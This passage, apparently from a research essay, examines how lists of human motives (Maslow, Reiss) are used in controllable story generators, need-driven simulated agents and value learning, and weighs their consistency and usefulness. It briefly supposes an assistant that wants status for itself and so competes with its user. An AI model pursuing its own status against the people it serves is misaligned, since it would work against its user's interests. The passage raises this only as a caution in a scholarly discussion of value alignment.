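All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and several are small or designed mainly for speed. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher, especially if they were better at choosing a single motive. How much higher they could score on Reiss's list is uncertain, because even a panel of people given only the test's instructions and definitions reached an F1 of about 74.

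## Use of the lists in story generators, simulated agents and statements of human values

A list of motives could still be useful in a working system even if readers apply it inconsistently. Researchers have used need labels to control the stories a program writes, and need scores to decide what a simulated person does next. Both uses are less strict than labelling, because a story or a simulated day can be convincing without matching one correct answer.

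### Writing a story to fit a need

*Controllable Multi-Character Psychology-Oriented Story Generation* (Xu, Tresp and colleagues, 2020) describes SoCP, a generator built from Story Commonsense. The user supplies a first sentence, the characters, a sequence of emotions for each character, and labels from both Maslow's and Reiss's lists. In the paper's example, Jervis has been single for a long time, the Maslow label is love, and the Reiss labels are contact and romance. In the story, he then meets a nice girl at the grocery store. Before the program writes each word, one part of it selects a character to write about, and another sets how much weight to give that character's emotions and motives.

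Xu and colleagues measured control over the emotions only, leaving out the motives because of "the complexity of psychological state". They trained a classifier to check whether each sentence expressed the requested emotion, and accuracy was 88% to 89%, compared with 65% for a plain generator. Their sample stories also vary the emotions while keeping the motives fixed. In one set, Tiffany is a soccer player who has never scored a goal, and her labels are esteem and competition. She doesn't score or win a match in any of the nine continuations, so it is hard to see what the competition label contributed.

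In the largest version of SoCP, only about 4,000 stories had human annotations, so the researchers used Paul and Frank's classifier to add motive labels to roughly 11,000 more, although its F1 on the Reiss labels was below 40. Two of the researchers later worked on *CHAE* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a generator that lets the user control characters, actions and emotions.

*Psychology-guided Controllable Story Generation* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2022) provides a better test of motives. Its generator, PICS, uses only Maslow's five needs. Xie and Hu also worked on COMMA. Each five-sentence story has a chain of five needs and a chain of five emotions for its main character. In the paper's example, Mike goes on a date (love), gets hungry and goes to a restaurant (physiological), waits for slow service, complains, and receives an apology and a gift (esteem).

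PICS adds three parts to the language model BART. The first keeps a running memory of the needs and emotions so far, which it updates after each sentence:

new memory = g × update + (1 − g) × old memory.

The program learns to set g between 0 and 1, and a low value keeps most of what it had stored. The second part reads the complete chains, including later needs, so it can prepare for Mike's anger by making the service slow. The third part combines the first two with the text so far, and BART then writes the next sentence.

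The researchers removed the needs and the emotions in turn and retrained the program each time. They used a classifier to estimate how often the sentences fit the requested need or emotion. BLEU, the last column, measures word overlap with the story a person wrote.

| Version of PICS | Fits the need | Fits the emotion | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.64 | 0.45 | 15.89 |
| Without needs | 0.42 | 0.39 | 15.71 |
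| Without emotions | 0.51 | 0.35 | 15.64 |

The need labels clearly affect what PICS writes, but they barely bring its stories closer to the human ones. The classifier is also an unreliable measure, since it was trained on the same dataset and picked the annotated need only 64.6% of the time on stories written by people. By this measure, PICS's sentences already fit their labels about as well as human sentences do, so a higher score might only mean that PICS was writing more stereotyped sentences.

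Human judges give some independent support. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how well the stories followed the needs, they gave PICS 2.16 and BART, which had the same chains as input, 1.69. They rated BART's stories as slightly more coherent (1.79 against 1.68). Overall, they preferred PICS in 52% of comparisons and BART in 18%, though agreement between judges on these preferences was low (kappa of about 0.28).

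The PICS experiments remove Maslow's list without trying another in its place, so they can't show that Maslow's needs work better than other labels. One of the published examples suggests that much simpler labels might be enough. In that story, Tory has doubts about getting married, and the original chain of needs ends with love. When the researchers changed the last two needs to physiological, the couple went out for a romantic dinner. A label such as "food" would probably have had the same effect. A fair comparison would involve training PICS on other lists and on five groups of sentences that a program had sorted by topic, then asking readers which stories they preferred.

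The labels are also biased towards needs lower in Maslow's hierarchy. Each sentence gets only the need with the most votes, and Xie and colleagues settle ties in favour of the lower need, although its place in the hierarchy has no bearing on which reader is right. Nora's cake, with two votes each for love and esteem, would therefore count as love.

### Agents with need scores

Simulated agents use the lists differently because their needs have to change over time. *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent called D2A with eleven desire scores. A language model uses the scores to propose and select activities that would satisfy the agent's desires, without instructions from a user.

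*Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) gives a formula for updating such a score in a related system based on Maslow's hierarchy. In words,

new score = the smaller of the maximum score and (old score + changes from the agent's own acts + changes from other events).

Suppose an agent's social need is 40% satisfied. Visiting a neighbour adds 20 points, but the neighbour is a little cold, which subtracts 5, so the need is now 55% satisfied. A language model sets the size of these changes, so the result depends partly on the model's estimate of how a cold welcome affects people.

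This system's agents are also supposed to meet basic needs before advanced ones, which restores the ordering in Maslow's theory that the annotation datasets left out. Given Tay and Diener's findings, this ordering is a fair description of what people tend to do first, but a poor rule for an agent meant to be lonely and hungry at the same time.

D2A's success is weak evidence for its particular set of desires. Wang and colleagues compared it with agents that had no desire scores, so its advantage could come from having any record of its own condition. An agent with a record that it last ate nine hours ago will eat at a sensible time, whichever theory its list of desires comes from. The researchers also varied how they described the scores to the model, how widely the planner searched and whether the agent planned, but they kept the same desires in these tests. They say that the framework can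 adapt to other sets of motives. If so, they could run it with Reiss's sixteen desires, or with eleven made-up ones, and see whether the simulated days looked any less human.

Other designers have chosen very different lists. *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) uses basic needs such as hunger, health and energy, along with emotion and closeness to other agents. *Emotional Cognitive Modeling Framework with Desire-Driven Objective Optimization for LLM-empowered Agent* (2025) cites the Theory of Needs but tracks income, health and social rank. Each list probably suits its simulation, and designers seem to treat the list as adjustable.

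*Learning to Simulate Daily Activities via Modeling Dynamic Human Needs* (2023) takes a more data-driven approach. One network generates activities, and a second rewards it for realistic ones. The generator has separate levels for Maslow's needs, whose strength can change gradually or jump after an event. Even if it reproduced people's schedules perfectly, the quantity in its "esteem" level might not represent anyone's wish for respect, because many combinations of hidden quantities can produce the same schedule.

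Critics of D2A want richer motives. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) objects that D2A's desires come from text prompts and aren't based on persistent needs, and that D2A doesn't learn from its actions. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) argues that such needs are often reactive, like hunger, and miss the trade-offs people make between values. Its own agent, ValuePlanner, replaces the list of needs with values from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. ValuePlanner also plans differently, so a comparison with D2A couldn't isolate the effect of the values.

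*Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024) recommends human-like motives for language models in general, citing catalogues from Henry Murray's (1938) to Reiss's (2004). It predicts that such motives will improve mutual understanding and "value alignment with humans". Shared terms may well help with understanding, but having human motives is different from serving human values. A simulated person should sometimes seek status or revenge because people do, but an assistant that wanted status for itself might compete with its user.

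### The case for recording reasons

The best argument for a value vocabulary starts from a weakness in recording only what people choose. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, points out that a preference, as economists define it, is a black box that shows which of two options a person chooses but not why.

One of Sotala's examples is a children's game with two trays of treats, in which a child receives the tray they didn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the larger tray even though they understand the rule. A machine that learned only from their choices would infer that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala also notes that the brain has distinct processes for wanting and liking, so people can crave what they don't enjoy.

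The reasons behind people's objections matter even more when the world changes. Under American law, landowners once controlled the space above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes were invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A machine given only the information that landowners object to trespass would have grounded every flight. If it had also been told that they wanted to live safely and use their land in peace, it could have inferred that a plane far overhead was no great threat to either.

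Motive labels record reasons of roughly this kind, but Sotala doesn't propose a fixed list. He suggests that values are concepts people form from situations that have rewarded them before, and that feelings attached to those concepts help guide their choices. These concepts can be very specific. For the band instructor in Story Commonsense, a band that plays in tune could itself be a value, whereas in Maslow's list it falls under esteem.

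de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, raises a different difficulty. People care about far more than they can ever show by acting, so a machine has to infer most of their values from a small sample. He argues that this is possible because values have a rational structure, which lets a machine infer some of them from others. If Nora wants friends nearby, for instance, she probably also wants the bus route to her old neighbourhood to survive. A flat list of sixteen desires contains no such connections, though a label could be the starting point for finding them.

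### Four requirements for a value vocabulary

Sotala complained in *Desiderata for a model of human values* (2015) that general proposals for value learning offer no criteria for telling whether a machine has learned the right values. Four requirements seem reasonable for a list of motives. It should cover what people care about, different labellers should apply it consistently, its distinctions should matter for decisions, and its terms should have some bearing on what people endorse.

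Coverage depends on both the list and the labelling method. A machine that labels only actions will miss any desire that never leads to one. Broad terms can also make coverage look better than it is. The wish for a particular forest to outlive you and the wish for fairer taxes could both be labelled idealism, and a machine couldn't recover either wish from that label. Some wants may not even exist until a question prompts them. A guest who has no view about tea or coffee until the host offers both has no earlier preference for a list to cover.

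Labellers can apply both lists consistently under good conditions, as the trained students did in MultivationBench. In everyday use, consistency would be closer to that of the 2018 crowd workers unless the labellers, human or machine, had learned the same conventions.

How accurate a label needs to be depends on the decision it is used for. Suppose Nora is equally likely to want affection or respect, and an assistant can either introduce her to her neighbours or praise her baking. These invented scores show how much each response would help her.

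| Response | If she wants affection | If she wants respect |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce her | 10 | 4 |
| Praise her baking | 2 | 8 |

Without a label, the assistant should introduce her, for an expected score of 7. A label that is always right lets it choose the better response each time and score 9. If the label is right 80% of the time, the expected score is 7.8. If it is right 60% of the time, the expected score is 7, the same as without a label, because introducing her has the higher expected score even when the label is "respect". In this example, the label helps only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time.

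Finer labels can therefore make decisions worse if they are harder for people or programs to apply, as Reiss's desires were in MultivationBench. They are worth the extra errors only where the finer distinction changes the right response. An assistant can book a table without knowing whether a couple wants romance or social contact, but it should probably find out before arranging something romantic, such as a violinist.

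### Vengeance, status and what people endorse

The man in the earlier example slashes the tyres of someone who insulted him. Vengeance, from Reiss's original list, is the correct label for his motive, and every reader might agree on it. Separating revenge from a wish to win also matters for deciding what to do about him. But a machine that treated the label as a goal to serve would help him take further revenge.

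The label records only what moved him to act, so neither his own view of the motive nor the car owner's interests would change it. He may be ashamed of the motive by the morning, like the drug addict in Sotala's paper who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. Even if he stands by his revenge completely, the machine still has to consider the owner of the car.

Status is a harder case because it is often harmless. If a woman works late every night to win a promotion, mostly so that her colleagues will admire her, "status" is the right label for her motive. She might be happy with that ambition, or she might say, if asked, that she would rather be at home with her children and can't seem to stop. An assistant should probably help her prepare for the interview in the first case and help her keep her evenings free in the second. Status also depends on rank, so if her colleagues all use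 the same assistant, it can't move them all to the top.

None of the annotation studies would help the assistant tell these cases apart, because annotators recorded why a character acted, but nobody asked them whether the character would approve of the reason. Higher agreement between annotators wouldn't provide that information. A more realistic simulation wouldn't either, since its agents would neglect their children for a promotion as often as people do.

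Defenders of the lists can reply that a value vocabulary can describe what people want and leave the question of what a machine should do to a later step. Muehlhauser and Helm, who argue that human values are complex and hard to specify, recommend theories based on ideal preferences, roughly what people would want under better conditions for judging. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* describes a well-known proposal of this kind by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a machine predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The paper calls that definition vague and argues for grounding human values in evolutionary psychology instead. Any of these approaches could use a record of people's actual motives as evidence.

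The reply is convincing but limited. If a system has a record that the man slashed tyres because he wanted revenge, it can suggest that he demand an apology, and if it has a record that the woman worked late because she wanted admiration, it can ask her whether admiration is worth the evenings. A record of the actions alone would give it much less to ask about.

A list of motives used to judge people's actions has to include the motives they are least proud of, but the Reiss labels in Story Commonsense leave out vengeance. If a man with a knife wants revenge and his motive is labelled "honor" instead, a later judgement based on that label would be too favorable to him.
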